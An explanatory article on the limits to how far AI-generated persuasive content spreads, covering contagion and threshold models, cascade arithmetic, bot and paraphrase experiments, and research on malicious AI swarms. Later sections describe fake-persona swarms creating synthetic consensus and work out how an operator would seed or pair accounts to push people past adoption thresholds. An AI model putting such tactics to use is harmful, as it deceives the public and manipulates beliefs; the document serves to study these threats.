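# Limits on how far AI-generated persuasive content can spread through social networks

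## How content and beliefs spread from person to person

AI-generated persuasive content is writing, imagery or conversation that an AI system produces to change what people think or do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write posts, news articles or arguments tailored to one reader for almost nothing, as often as an operator asks. Advertisers, parties and governments used to pay people for that work. Most of the tools for studying what still limits the effect of such content on a large population are older than language models. Political scientists worked out how people take in messages, and sociologists and physicists worked out how behaviour moves through a network.

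A message changes a population's views in four steps. Someone posts it, and someone else sees it, which counts as one exposure. That person accepts it, meaning it changes their view, and then passes it on. Discussions of propaganda often treat the number of posts as the number of readers, or the number of readers as the number of people persuaded. If 1,000 posts each reach 50 people and 2% of those people change their view, the posts persuade at most 1,000 people, and fewer if the same people saw several of them.

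Lowering the cost of producing text directly affects only the posting step. It may also affect the other steps if a model writes more convincing or more shareable text than a person would, but that requires separate evidence. The steps also don't always happen in order. People share articles they think are ridiculous, and they change their minds without telling anyone.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

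Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, modelled how opinions change in a public that hears two opposing streams of argument at once. In his model, people first receive a message, then accept or reject it. His 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, gave a rule for each step, and Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, reproduce both. Under the reception axiom, the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. Under the resistance axiom, people resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the clash.

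People who follow politics closely receive nearly every message but reject most of those from the other side, while people who ignore politics would accept many messages but receive hardly any. In a hypothetical case, a close follower receives an opposing message with probability 0.9 and accepts it with probability 0.1, so the chance of a change of view is 0.09. The chance is the same for a person who ignores politics, who receives the message with probability 0.1 and accepts it with probability 0.9. Someone in the middle, at 0.5 for each, changes with probability 0.25. Extra posts raise the chance of reception but not the chance of acceptance. The close follower's reception is already near its ceiling, so even ten times as many posts could raise the chance of a change only from 0.09 to 0.10. This is one form of saturation, the point at which more content brings few new exposures or little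 further change of view.

Zaller (1992), in the chapter *Basic processes of “attitude change”*, described acceptance as a shift in the balance of favourable and unfavourable considerations that a person carries about an issue, rather than as a conversion. This shift changes how the person tends to answer questions on the issue. On this account, a steady stream of messages could still move people even if no single message persuades anyone outright, though a matching stream from the other side could cancel the effect.

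Two decades later, Zaller (2012) judged in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the core of the model still worked but that the book had overstated how far political leaders can shape opinion. He cited Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but then give those positions little weight when they vote. So a persuasive effect, the average change in a stated view that exposure causes, may well be larger than the change in people's behavior.

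### Contacts and thresholds

Whether a person accepts a view also depends on who else holds it. A social network is a set of people and the ties between them, and a person's contacts are the people they have ties to. On a platform such as X, ties often run one way, from an account to its followers. Clustering is how much a person's contacts also have ties to each other. It is high among school friends and low among the readers of a national newspaper.

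Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, model how adoption depends on a person's contacts. In a simple contagion, every exposure has the same chance of causing adoption, regardless of whom the person met before, much as with an infection. In a complex contagion, adoption becomes more likely once several different contacts have adopted. The number required is the reinforcement threshold. Each exposure succeeds with probability p₁ below the threshold and with a higher probability p₂ at or above it.

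If p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.8 and the threshold is two contacts, a person exposed to two adopters adopts with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.84. In a simple contagion, where every exposure has a probability of 0.2, the figure would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36. The second exposure still helps in the simple case because it gives the person another chance to adopt. Wan and colleagues distinguish this effect of repetition from reinforcement, because repeated exposures can all come from one contact, whereas reinforcement requires different people. A joke or a piece of news probably spreads in a way close to simple contagion. Joining a protest is the usual example of complex contagion, and Damon Centola's experiments with online health forums tested whether clustering helps such behaviour spread.

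The idea of a threshold goes back to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which defined it as the proportion of a group that a person must see act before acting too. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the window still breaks but nobody follows, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

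Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied the same reasoning to rumours, since some people need to hear a story from more than one source before they believe it enough to repeat it. A population's average willingness to believe something is therefore a poor guide to how far the belief will spread.

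Granovetter's simplest model assumes that everyone sees everyone else. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, the sociologist Duncan Watts (2002) instead placed people on a network where they see only their own contacts and adopt once a set fraction of those contacts has adopted. A person with ten contacts needs one of them to adopt if the threshold is 10%, and three if it is 30%. A contact who posts the same claim thirty times still counts as one.

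A person's threshold is the fraction of their contacts who must adopt a belief before they do. A single contact is enough only when the threshold is at most 1/k, where k is the person's number of contacts. With fifty contacts and a threshold of 10%, for example, a person needs five contacts to adopt the belief first. The best-connected people could spread a belief furthest, but they are harder to convince because more of their contacts must adopt it first.

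Watts also found that densely connected networks can look more stable than they are. In his simulations of such networks, nearly every small disturbance died out at once, but very rarely one spread to everyone. This happened once in 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 people with about six contacts each, and nothing about the initial disturbance set it apart from the others. Where spread depends on thresholds, a long record of small cascades is therefore weaker evidence against a large one than it seems.

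### The arithmetic of cascades

Spread is easier to calculate for simple contagion. A cascade is the chain of shares that starts from one post, and its size is the number of people who shared the message, including the original poster. The sharing rate, R, is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. If each sharer shows a post to 100 people and one viewer in 200 shares it, R is 100 × 1/200, or 0.5.

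One poster produces R further sharers on average, those produce R² more, and so on. For R below 1 the expected size of the cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each person who shares a post prompts an average of R others to share it, and R is below 1, the expected number of sharers is 1/(1 − R), including the original poster. That is 2 sharers at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. These are averages, and most posts get no shares while a few get a great many. An operator who publishes N separate posts can expect N/(1 − R) sharers in total. At R = 0.5, 1,000 posts yield 2,000 sharers and 10,000 posts yield 20,000. Publishing more posts increases the number of sharers proportionally but doesn't make the spread self-sustaining.

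Watts and Peretti (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, offered this formula as business advice, counting people reached where the definition above counts sharers. They argued that a company that can buy a large first audience profits from sharing even when its campaign never goes viral. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, a longer version of the article, give figures for several campaigns that used software for forwarding appeals to friends. A detergent promotion had an R of only 0.041, but it started with 960,954 people and reached another 40,679 through sharing. An appeal for victims of Hurricane Katrina had an R of 0.769 and grew from 7,064 people to 30,608. None of the campaigns on that software kept R above 1. Each campaign's R is an average. In the Katrina appeal, the ratio of each generation to the one before varied between 0.63 and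 0.99 over the first eight steps.

Once R is high, small increases in it extend reach far more than extra posts do. Raising R from 0.10 to 0.15 enlarges the expected cascade by about 6%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the cascade. Watts and colleagues describe seven advertisements that an agency ran on the Huffington Post for a week. Six had an R between about 0.5 and 0.75. The seventh had an R of 0.97, and its 4,073 paid views led to 140,088 extra views, out of 188,669 for all seven.

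Nobody knows in advance which advertisement will succeed. In a contest that Watts and colleagues recount, a roomful of specialists failed to predict which of 60 websites would attract the most page views, and a sponsor might need dozens or hundreds of attempts to get one success. Cheap text makes hundreds of attempts affordable, which is probably the best argument that volume matters more than the formula suggests. If half of an operator's posts have an R of 0.1 and half have an R of 0.9, the average cascade is about 5.6 sharers, compared with 2 if every post had the average R of 0.5. The total still grows only in proportion to the number of posts, as long as every R stays below 1. But an operator who can identify the better half and post only those gets an average of 10 sharers per post.

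When R is above 1, the sum has no finite value. Each generation of sharers is larger on average than the last, and growth continues until too few people remain who have not seen the message. The number of starting posts matters much less in this case. A single post can still stop spreading by chance in its first few steps, and additional posts mainly reduce that risk. Whether AI-written content can raise R above 1 is therefore a separate question from how much of it there is.

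### What real platforms change

The formula assumes that sharers act independently and have attention to spare for every message. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, checked how well this model fits two sets of retweets. The average number of new sharers per sharer was 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for web links that users posted in October 2010. In both sets it stayed roughly constant over a range of generations, as the formula requires. But both sets leave out posts that nobody shared, and the links were sampled in a way that favoured popular ones, so the typical post presumably spreads less.

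The assumption about attention did less well. Gleeson and colleagues compared a model in which every follower has the same chance of sharing with one in which that chance is inversely proportional to the number of accounts the follower follows. The second, limited-attention model fit the data better. The same reasoning applies to a platform that fills up with machine-written posts. At R = 0.5, 1,000 posts produce 1,000 further sharers. If the number of posts doubles while people read and share no more than before, 2,000 posts still produce only 1,000 further sharers, and R falls to one third. The total rises from 2,000 sharers to 3,000, rather than the 4,000 that the formula predicts with a fixed R, and the entire increase comes from the new posters themselves. This limit applies to AI content as a whole. A single campaign that makes up a tiny share of everyone's feed mostly displaces other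 people's posts, so N/(1 − R) remains a fair guide to its spread.

Independence fails when people wait for several of their contacts to adopt a belief before adopting it themselves. Three persuaded contacts are enough to persuade the person in the earlier example, who has ten contacts and a threshold of 30%, but the same three spread among three such people persuade nobody. R therefore varies with how many adopters each person can already see, and where an operator places messages can matter more than how many there are.

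Ranked feeds can show a post to people who follow neither its author nor anyone who shared it. In the notes to its published feed code, X (2026) describes a For You page that mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that a machine-learning system retrieves from elsewhere on the platform, then ranks them all together. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the ranking model predicts each user's reactions from past behaviour such as likes, replies and time spent. A post can therefore gain views without being shared, so a count of sharers can miss a large part of its audience.

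## Clustering and reinforcement: the health-forum experiment

When people adopt something only after several of their contacts have, it matters whether those contacts know each other. Sociologists long assumed that anything spreads best through ties between people with no friends in common. Granovetter argued in 1973 that such ties, usually between acquaintances, bring news into circles of friends who otherwise all know the same things. Watts and Steven Strogatz later showed that a few of these long ties put everyone in a large, clustered population within a few steps of everyone else, so a few travellers between villages are enough for a disease to become an epidemic.

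Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, objected that this holds only where one contact is enough. They gave four reasons people might need more. A strike or a new technology may be worth joining only if others join too. Surprising claims are easier to believe when they come from several people. A new fashion can look deviant until enough friends have taken it up. Excitement also builds in a crowd. Of these reasons, credibility bears most directly on persuasive text. When different people tell the same odd story, a listener has less cause to suspect that one of them invented it.

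### Why long ties can fail

Centola and Macy worked through the argument on a ring of people, each with ties to the two nearest people on each side. In their example, each person adopts a behaviour once two contacts have adopted it. If a block of neighbours adopts, the next person along has ties to two of them and adopts too, and so on around the ring. Moving one end of a tie to someone on the far side would give a disease a shortcut, but the behaviour would not spread across it because the distant person would have only one contact who had adopted.

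To start the behaviour on the far side takes three ties into the same neighbourhood. Two of them convince one person, and the third combines with that convert to convince a second. If people need a adopting contacts, the number of ties is

a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1)/2,

which gives 1, 3, 6 and 10 for thresholds of one to four. Centola and Macy call this number the width of the bridge. Even on a ring of 16 people, three randomly placed ties almost never form such a bridge. Moving them also leaves gaps in the ring that stop the behaviour from spreading locally.

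A network with more ties than a behaviour needs to spread can lose some without stopping it. If each person has ten contacts, 15 ties join a person's circle to the next one, and a behaviour with a threshold of two needs only three of them. Some random rewiring then helps the behaviour spread, because it creates shortcuts while leaving enough ties between neighbouring circles. In simulations on a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each and a threshold of two, moderate rewiring sped up the spread, but once about a tenth of the ties were random, the behaviour almost never spread.

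Adding influential people did not solve the problem. Centola and Macy let a few people convince all their contacts single-handedly, while lowering everyone else's influence to keep the average the same. But it still took several of those contacts to convince each of their own friends.

### What happened in the health forum

Testing this requires control over who is connected to whom, which researchers rarely have on a real network. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) built the networks himself. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites, and each made an anonymous profile with a user name, an avatar and a list of health interests. He then assigned each person a fixed set of "health buddies". Participants couldn't write to their buddies or learn who they were, but they received emails from the study about what their buddies had done.

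Centola randomly assigned each person to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were also buddies with each other. He reshuffled the ties in the random networks to remove this overlap, while leaving everyone with the same number of buddies, either six or eight. He ran six three-week trials, each with one network of each kind, and each network had between 98 and 144 places.

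The behaviour was registering for an online forum where members could find and rate health resources. Only participants could see the forum, so they could not have found it through advertising or outside friends. Each network started with one randomly placed "seed", whose buddies received an invitation to register. Whenever a participant registered, their buddies received an invitation too, so someone with three registered buddies got three invitations. The 12 networks had 1,540 places for 1,528 participants, which suggests that the 12 seeds were not people.

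On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26% in the random ones. Registrations also came more than four times as fast, at about one an hour rather than one every four hours. People who received a second message were significantly more likely to register than those who received only one, and a third message added a smaller increase. Further messages had no detectable effect, though few people received that many.

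People who received more messages before registering were also more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one message ever came back, compared with more than 30% after two messages and 40% after three. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between networks, because Centola randomised the networks but not the number of messages. People who registered after several messages probably also joined later, when other members had added more to read.

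The 38% adoption in the random networks matters as much as the gap because it shows that one message was enough for some people. If everyone had needed two adopting contacts, a single seed could not have recruited anyone, since each of its buddies had only one. Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for behaviour that demands more than filling in a form, such as dieting or getting vaccinated, but his experiment did not test that.

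### Adoption below the threshold

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2019), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, asked how Centola and Macy's argument changes if people occasionally adopt after one contact. In their model, a person with two adopting contacts always adopts, and a person with only one adopts with a small probability q at each step. They start with the same ring of people with four contacts each, where the behaviour reaches all n people in n/2 steps. They then keep everyone's ties to their immediate neighbours and replace the rest with random ones. This would stop the spread if adoption always required two contacts, but with chance adoption the behaviour reaches everyone in a time that grows roughly as √n/q.

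At first the behaviour spreads along the ring, one chance adoption at a time, until a stretch of neighbours has adopted it. Each of them has about two random ties to people elsewhere. Once the stretch is around √n people long, some distant person probably has ties to two of its members, for the same reason that two people in a modest crowd often share a birthday. That person adopts, and a new stretch starts to grow around them. So the long ties do provide reinforcement once enough people have adopted for two of the ties to reach the same person.

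Ignoring constants and slow-growing factors, √n/q is 20,000 steps for a million people and a q of 5%, compared with 500,000 on the original ring. Spread is faster with random ties whenever q is well above 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a million people. The rate of chance adoption needed falls as the population grows.

Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from Facebook friendships at American colleges. With q at 5%, randomly moving a tenth of the ties shortened the average time to reach 90% of people in all five sets of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% more ties between people who already had a friend in common. These comparisons measure speed, and the main simulations assume that adopters keep influencing their contacts indefinitely, which suits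 a visible habit better than a post that drops out of the feed within a day.

### Reach against reinforcement

The model by Wan and colleagues covers both results. In it, the chance of adoption per exposure rises from p₁ to p₂ at a threshold of i different adopters. The model also includes a time of influence, T, which is the number of steps for which an adopter can affect others. T is long for a changed profile picture and short for a "like" on a post that newer posts soon bury.

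Take two adopters with ten contacts each, where i is 2 and T is 1. In a large random network their contacts hardly ever overlap, so 20 people see one adopter each. If the two are neighbours on a clustered ring they reach only 10 people, but eight of those see both. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.8, the expected numbers of new adopters are

random: 20 × 0.05 = 1

clustered: 2 × 0.05 + 8 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 6.6.

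On the random network, two adopters produce only one more between them, so the behaviour soon dies out. If p₁ rises to 0.15, they produce three, and the behaviour then grows in many places at once, while on the clustered ring it can spread only at the edges of the group that has already adopted it.

Spread on a random network sustains itself once p₁ exceeds

p₁* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T),

where k is the number of contacts. When T is 1 this is simply 1/(k − 1), the point at which the sharing rate R reaches 1. With ten contacts, p₁ must exceed about 0.11 if influence lasts one step but only 0.023 if it lasts five. Across all combinations in which p₂ is at least as high as p₁, Wan and colleagues found four regions.

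| Chance of adopting below the threshold (p₁) | Chance at or above it (p₂) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The behaviour reaches more people on clustered networks |
| Just enough to sustain spread over random ties | Not much higher | The behaviour reaches more people on random networks |
| High enough on both networks | High enough on both networks | Wide adoption on both, sooner on random networks |
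| Low | Low | Little spread on either |

Clustered networks had an advantage of at least 5% of the population in at most 22% of the combinations. The 22% figure came from runs with ten contacts, a threshold of two and one step of influence. Longer influence and higher thresholds both lowered this share. The advantage also required p₂ to be at least 1.9 times p₁, and Wan and colleagues note that studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two.

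The 22% is a share of the model's combinations, and real behaviour is not spread evenly among them. A post that one viewer in 200 shares has a p₁ of 0.005. It will hardly spread on either kind of network unless people have about 200 contacts each, or are far more likely to share a post after seeing it from several contacts.

On this account, Centola's result is compatible with that of Eckles and colleagues. Centola's participants had few buddies, and each registration presumably influenced others only briefly, both of which favour clustering. Eckles and colleagues assumed lasting influence and some adoption after one contact, which favour random ties. Which conditions are typical remains in dispute, but the low ratios in the peer-influence studies suggest that clustering usually helps less than Centola and Macy expected.

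### Academics who moved to Bluesky

Between 2023 and 2024, many academics who used X opened accounts on Bluesky, a rival platform. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) matched 276,431 academics on X against all 16.7 million Bluesky accounts and found that 18% had joined by December 2024. Contacts often joined at about the same time, which could mean that they influenced each other or only that similar people reacted to the same news.

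Brazil suspended X under a court order on 30 August 2024, which allowed Quelle and colleagues to separate the two. About 7% of the 4,021 Brazilian academics in the data joined Bluesky over the next 30 days, compared with 0.37% across the whole network. Quelle and colleagues grouped academics outside Brazil, whom the ban did not cover, by how many Brazilians they already followed. The groups had joined at similar rates before the ban. Afterwards, those who followed four or more Brazilians were over 7% more likely to join than those who followed none, and two-thirds of the increase came in the first week.

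That is a relative increase in a monthly rate well below 1%, so the ban led few people outside Brazil to move. The increase is good evidence that contacts mattered, but less clear evidence of how they mattered. The ban also took Brazilian colleagues off X, which made X less useful to anyone who followed them, whether or not their arrival on Bluesky persuaded anybody.

For the whole period, Quelle and colleagues used 225 characteristics to match academics whose contacts had just joined with similar academics whose contacts had not. One contact joining more than doubled a person's chance of joining the next day, and the effect faded within a week. In the unmatched data, similarity between contacts explained 62% of the apparent effect of one contact joining and up to 93% for three or more. Raw data on who adopts after whom can therefore greatly exaggerate reinforcement.

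Neither comparison shows whether the contagion was simple or complex. To judge that, the team simulated cascades with known causes, trained a classifier on them and applied it to 49,510 academics who had joined. It labelled 63.6% of the moves as simple contagion, 31.8% as reactions to outside events such as the American election, and 3.6% as complex contagion. A separate test, based on the order in which well-connected people joined, supported this result. But the evidence for simple contagion is weaker than the evidence for peer influence, because the accuracy of the labels depends on the simulations and the classifier does not model similarity between contacts.

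Even so, the finding is surprising, because a social network is of little use without one's contacts, and theory would predict that people need reinforcement before they join. Quelle and colleagues' explanation is that Bluesky was easy to try. Academics could keep both accounts, and by early 2025 only 18.6% of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts.

A person can use two platforms at once but can't easily believe that a vaccine is both safe and dangerous, and giving up a view may mean falling out with friends who share it. Opening an account is also a single recorded act, while a belief can change gradually and revert unnoticed. Staying on Bluesky may have depended on more contacts than joining did. Academics were later active on 12.6% more days for every extra 10 percentage points of their available X contacts that they followed on their first day. This is a correlation,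 but it resembles the pattern of return visits in Centola's forum.

### When a belief needs reinforcement

In *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2023) suggest that the answer depends on a person's other beliefs. Their example is Bob, a fictional tennis fan who admires Roger Federer, detests match-fixing and hears that Federer has fixed a match. The model treats each belief as a link between two ideas, with a strength from −1 to 1. Bob links Federer with good (+1), match-fixing with good (−1) and Federer with match-fixing (−1). Three beliefs fit together when the product of their strengths is positive, as it is here.

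When a contact passes on a belief, the listener's own version changes by

α × (the contact's belief) + β × (the product of the listener's other two beliefs),

and the result stays between −1 and 1. In the main simulations α is 1.5 and β is 1. A friend's accusation against Federer adds 1.5 to the link between him and match-fixing, Bob's other beliefs take back 1, and the link moves from −1 to −0.5. Two more accusations would bring it to 0 and then to 0.5, at which point Bob believes the charge. A single denial from another friend would then return it to −1.

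Now suppose Bob already believes the accusation but still admires Federer and hates match-fixing. These beliefs clash, and one denial is enough to flip the link from 1 to −1, because the denial and his other beliefs both push it toward −1.

Aiyappa and colleagues simulated a person with 39 contacts, some of whom held a rival set of beliefs. When the person's own beliefs conflicted with each other and the rival set was consistent, a few such contacts were often enough to change the person's beliefs, and each further contact raised the chance of a change by less, as in simple contagion. When both sets were consistent, the chance of a change stayed low until many contacts held the rival set and then rose steeply, as in complex contagion. On larger networks, random ties favoured the spread of beliefs that resolved a conflict, while clustering favoured beliefs that had to displace a consistent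 set.

These results are about simulated people, and "complex" has a looser meaning here than it did for Centola and Macy. The formula ignores who is speaking, so three accusations from one friend move Bob as far as three from different friends. The effect on him depends on how many of the messages he hears favour each side. In this model, one account that posts often could have as much influence as several contacts. Centola and Macy's point about credibility suggests that real listeners would give such an account less weight.

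Coherence also helps minorities in an earlier model from *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity* (2015), where a few zealots with highly coherent beliefs can overturn a consensus and coherence protects fringe groups from mainstream views. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and notes that the more coherent the new beliefs are, the smaller the committed minority needs to be. If that holds outside the models, a campaign would gain more from claims that form a consistent story than from the same number of unrelated false claims.

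### What this means for placing messages

Researchers still can't say in general which kind of spread to expect. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) treats the question as open even for social norms, a standard example of complex contagion. The answer determines the best strategy for an operator who can put messages in front of people anywhere in a network. If one contact is enough, the operator should scatter messages as widely as possible, so that each reaches someone new. If people need reinforcement, the operator should message the same people from several accounts and then move on to an overlapping group.

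Suppose an operator can show 1,000 messages, each from one account to one person, and p₁ is 0.01. Sending them to 1,000 different people produces about 10 adopters. Sending them in pairs from different accounts to 500 people produces about 104 if the second message has a 0.2 chance of persuading someone the first did not, and still about 10 if that chance stays at 0.01. Because p₁ is so small, pairing loses almost no adopters even in the second case, so an operator who doesn't know which kind of contagion applies has good reason to do it. Random ties help a behaviour spread in the model by Wan and colleagues because they carry it to new places, but this operator can already reach those places directly.

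The gain from pairing depends on people treating the operator's accounts as separate contacts, and experiments with bots have tested whether they do. The operator also controls only the first step. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) points out that in large networks, the paths a complex contagion could take beyond a person's own contacts are often vast and unknown. Those paths need not be local. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), sites such as Facebook can provide wide bridges between people who live far apart, so an online community with members in many countries could supply the reinforcement that a neighbourhood once did.

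Settled beliefs are harder to change because the target's friends keep talking too. In Bob's case one denial undoes three accusations, so the operator would have to keep outnumbering his friends on a subject they care about. Persuading people about a new subject is easier, because few of them have settled beliefs about it and their friends seldom bring it up.

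## Fake accounts as a source of reinforcement

People who adopt a view only after hearing it from several contacts are hard to persuade with one persistent account. An operator could get around this by running several accounts that each look like a different person. That used to take staff, because every account needs its own history and way of talking, and someone has to answer replies. A language model can do most of this work for thousands of accounts. If people treat fake contacts like real ones, the need for several contacts limits an operator only as long as accounts are expensive to run.

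### The case for AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), is the best-known version of this argument. The group of 22 includes computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated fixed messages on a schedule.

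The harm closest to the threshold argument is what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus. Accounts in many separate communities voice the same view in each community's own style, and they also like posts that support it. People conclude that the view is widely held and move towards it, because they respond to what their peers think more than to evidence. A thousand accounts run by one operator look like a thousand people with independent opinions, and those who are taken in may pass the view on themselves.

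Schroeder and colleagues treat AI-supported election interference as documented, citing deepfakes and fabricated news outlets around the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also treat as documented the laboratory experiments in which language models shifted firmly held beliefs. But they describe the ways swarms could harm democracy, including through synthetic consensus, as "conditional claims". These harms are more likely on platforms that reward coordinated posting and make it hard to tell who is behind an account, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified outlets.

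A follow-up paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct a set of AI-written personas. At the third, agents adjust a campaign with less supervision, and at the fourth they also revise its intermediate goals. Synthetic consensus needs only the second level, since several accounts that pass for different people are enough. The lack of clear evidence for autonomous swarms is therefore only weak evidence that synthetic consensus is not occurring.

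### The arithmetic of seeding

Suppose everyone has ten contacts and adopts a view once two of them hold it. An operator replaces a share s of all contacts, chosen at random, with fake accounts that express the view. The chance that a person has at least two fake contacts is

1 − (1 − s)^10 − 10s(1 − s)^9,

where the second term is the chance of having none and the third is the chance of having exactly one. With 1% of contacts seeded, about 0.4% of people reach the threshold. With 10% seeded, about 26% do, so ten times the seeding yields about sixty times the adoption.

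| Contacts needed to adopt | Adoption with 1% seeded | Adoption with 10% seeded | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 65% | 7 times |
| Two | 0.43% | 26% | 62 times |
| Three | 0.011% | 7.0% | about 600 times |

The jump occurs because two of the same person's contacts must be fake. Ten contacts make 45 pairs, and the chance that both contacts in a given pair are fake is s², which rises a hundredfold when s rises tenfold. The actual increase is smaller because at 10% many people have more than the two fake contacts required.

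These figures cover only the first round. Each new adopter is a real contact of ten other people and counts towards their thresholds. If ties are random and everyone with at least two adopting contacts, real or fake, adopts permanently, 1% seeding produces adoption of 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.1% in the first three rounds and reaches nearly everyone in about a dozen. With 0.5% seeding, adoption stalls at about 0.2% of people. A small increase in the number of fake accounts could therefore determine whether adoption stalls or reaches nearly everyone, at least in a network without clustering. But the model also implies that anyone who controlled 1% of contacts could convert a whole population to anything, which suggests that some of its assumptions are badly wrong.

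Part of the sixtyfold gain also arises because random seeding is wasteful at low levels. In a population of a million, 1% of contacts is 100,000 placements, which bring about 4,300 people to the threshold in the first round. An operator who could place the same accounts in pairs would bring 50,000 people to it. With pairing, ten times as many accounts would produce only ten times the adoption.

The most important assumption is that people count the fake accounts among their contacts. They have to notice the accounts, take them for separate people and give them some of the trust they would give a colleague or friend. If only one fake account in five meets these conditions, seeding 10% of contacts works like seeding 2%, and the share of people who reach the threshold falls from 26% to 1.6%. When the threshold is steep, small differences in how convincing the accounts are therefore matter as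 much as small differences in their number.

### Bots that spread hashtags

A Twitter experiment that predates large language models is the most direct test of whether people respond more to several fake accounts than to one. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment, which used 39 automated accounts built by students at the Technical University of Denmark. Each account claimed to be in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its own interests and profile picture. Together they had about 25,000 followers by November 2014. When someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too, so many users ended up following several.

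Over about two and a half weeks the bots introduced eight hashtags that were new to Twitter. One encouraged flu vaccination, another invited people to put a celebrity's face on a turkey, and a third spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. Each bot posted two original tweets per hashtag and retweeted some of the other bots, so a user who followed only one bot could see messages from several.

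Mønsted and colleagues compared simple and complex contagion as explanations of who retweeted. Their simple model counts every tweet a person sees, while their complex model counts only the different accounts the tweets came from. They could not observe which tweets people saw, so they repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions about how likely a user was to see each one. The complex model fit better under every assumption, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, although the gap was small when they assumed users saw fewer than one tweet in ten. The simple model predicted too few retweets after a handful of exposures and too many after a large number.

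This supports the swarm argument on an important point, since fairly crude bots posting partly recycled material seem to have counted as separate sources. But the team didn't randomise how many bots each person followed. The bots gained many followers by following people who tend to follow back, and someone who follows back four strangers may retweet more anyway than someone who follows back one. Retweeting a turkey hashtag also takes little effort and commits nobody to a belief. The experiment is decent evidence that fake accounts can reinforce each other's messages, but it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about vaccination or anything else.

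### Rewording and apparent agreement

Many influence campaigns have posted the same text from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. Readers who notice the repetition may guess that the posts come from one source, but a language model can reword the message for each account. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the reworded messages AIPasta and test them on 1,200 Americans. They had ChatGPT paraphrase messages from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 American election was stolen and the other that a group of elites had planned the COVID-19 pandemic.

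Participants read ten posts about each campaign. In the copypasta group, seven of the ten repeated one message word for word, while in the AIPasta group those seven each worded it differently. A control group saw no repeated message. Participants then rated how true the campaign's claims were, how many people agreed with them and how likely they were to share a post.

AIPasta, which rewords a message, raised the perceived level of agreement by 1.7 points relative to the control group, a statistically significant difference. Copypasta, which repeats the message word for word, raised it by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The 0.5-point difference between the two was not significant either (p = 0.49). The experiment therefore shows that a feed full of reworded messages can make a claim look more popular, but not that rewording works better than copying.

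The effects on belief were weaker. Neither kind of repetition significantly changed belief in the exact claim, a related claim or the campaign's overall story. AIPasta raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 on a six-point scale, which was within the margin of error. In an analysis that Dash and colleagues had not planned, AIPasta raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Republicans already believed these claims more, so the result might mean that apparent agreement strengthens views people already lean towards. The result is weak evidence until it is replicated.

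Copypasta made people less willing to share the posts, while AIPasta caused no significant drop. Rewording may therefore help a campaign mainly by avoiding the irritation that copying causes. It didn't hide the posts' purpose, since participants in both groups gave average ratings above 5 out of 6 when asked whether the posts' authors were trying to convince them.

Dash and colleagues regard their results as a likely lower bound, because people in a real campaign would see the messages over weeks. Most participants also probably had settled opinions about both campaigns, and perceived agreement rose more among people who knew less about the topic, so the tactic might work better with an unfamiliar claim. But the experiment devoted seven posts out of ten to the same message, which few real feeds do.

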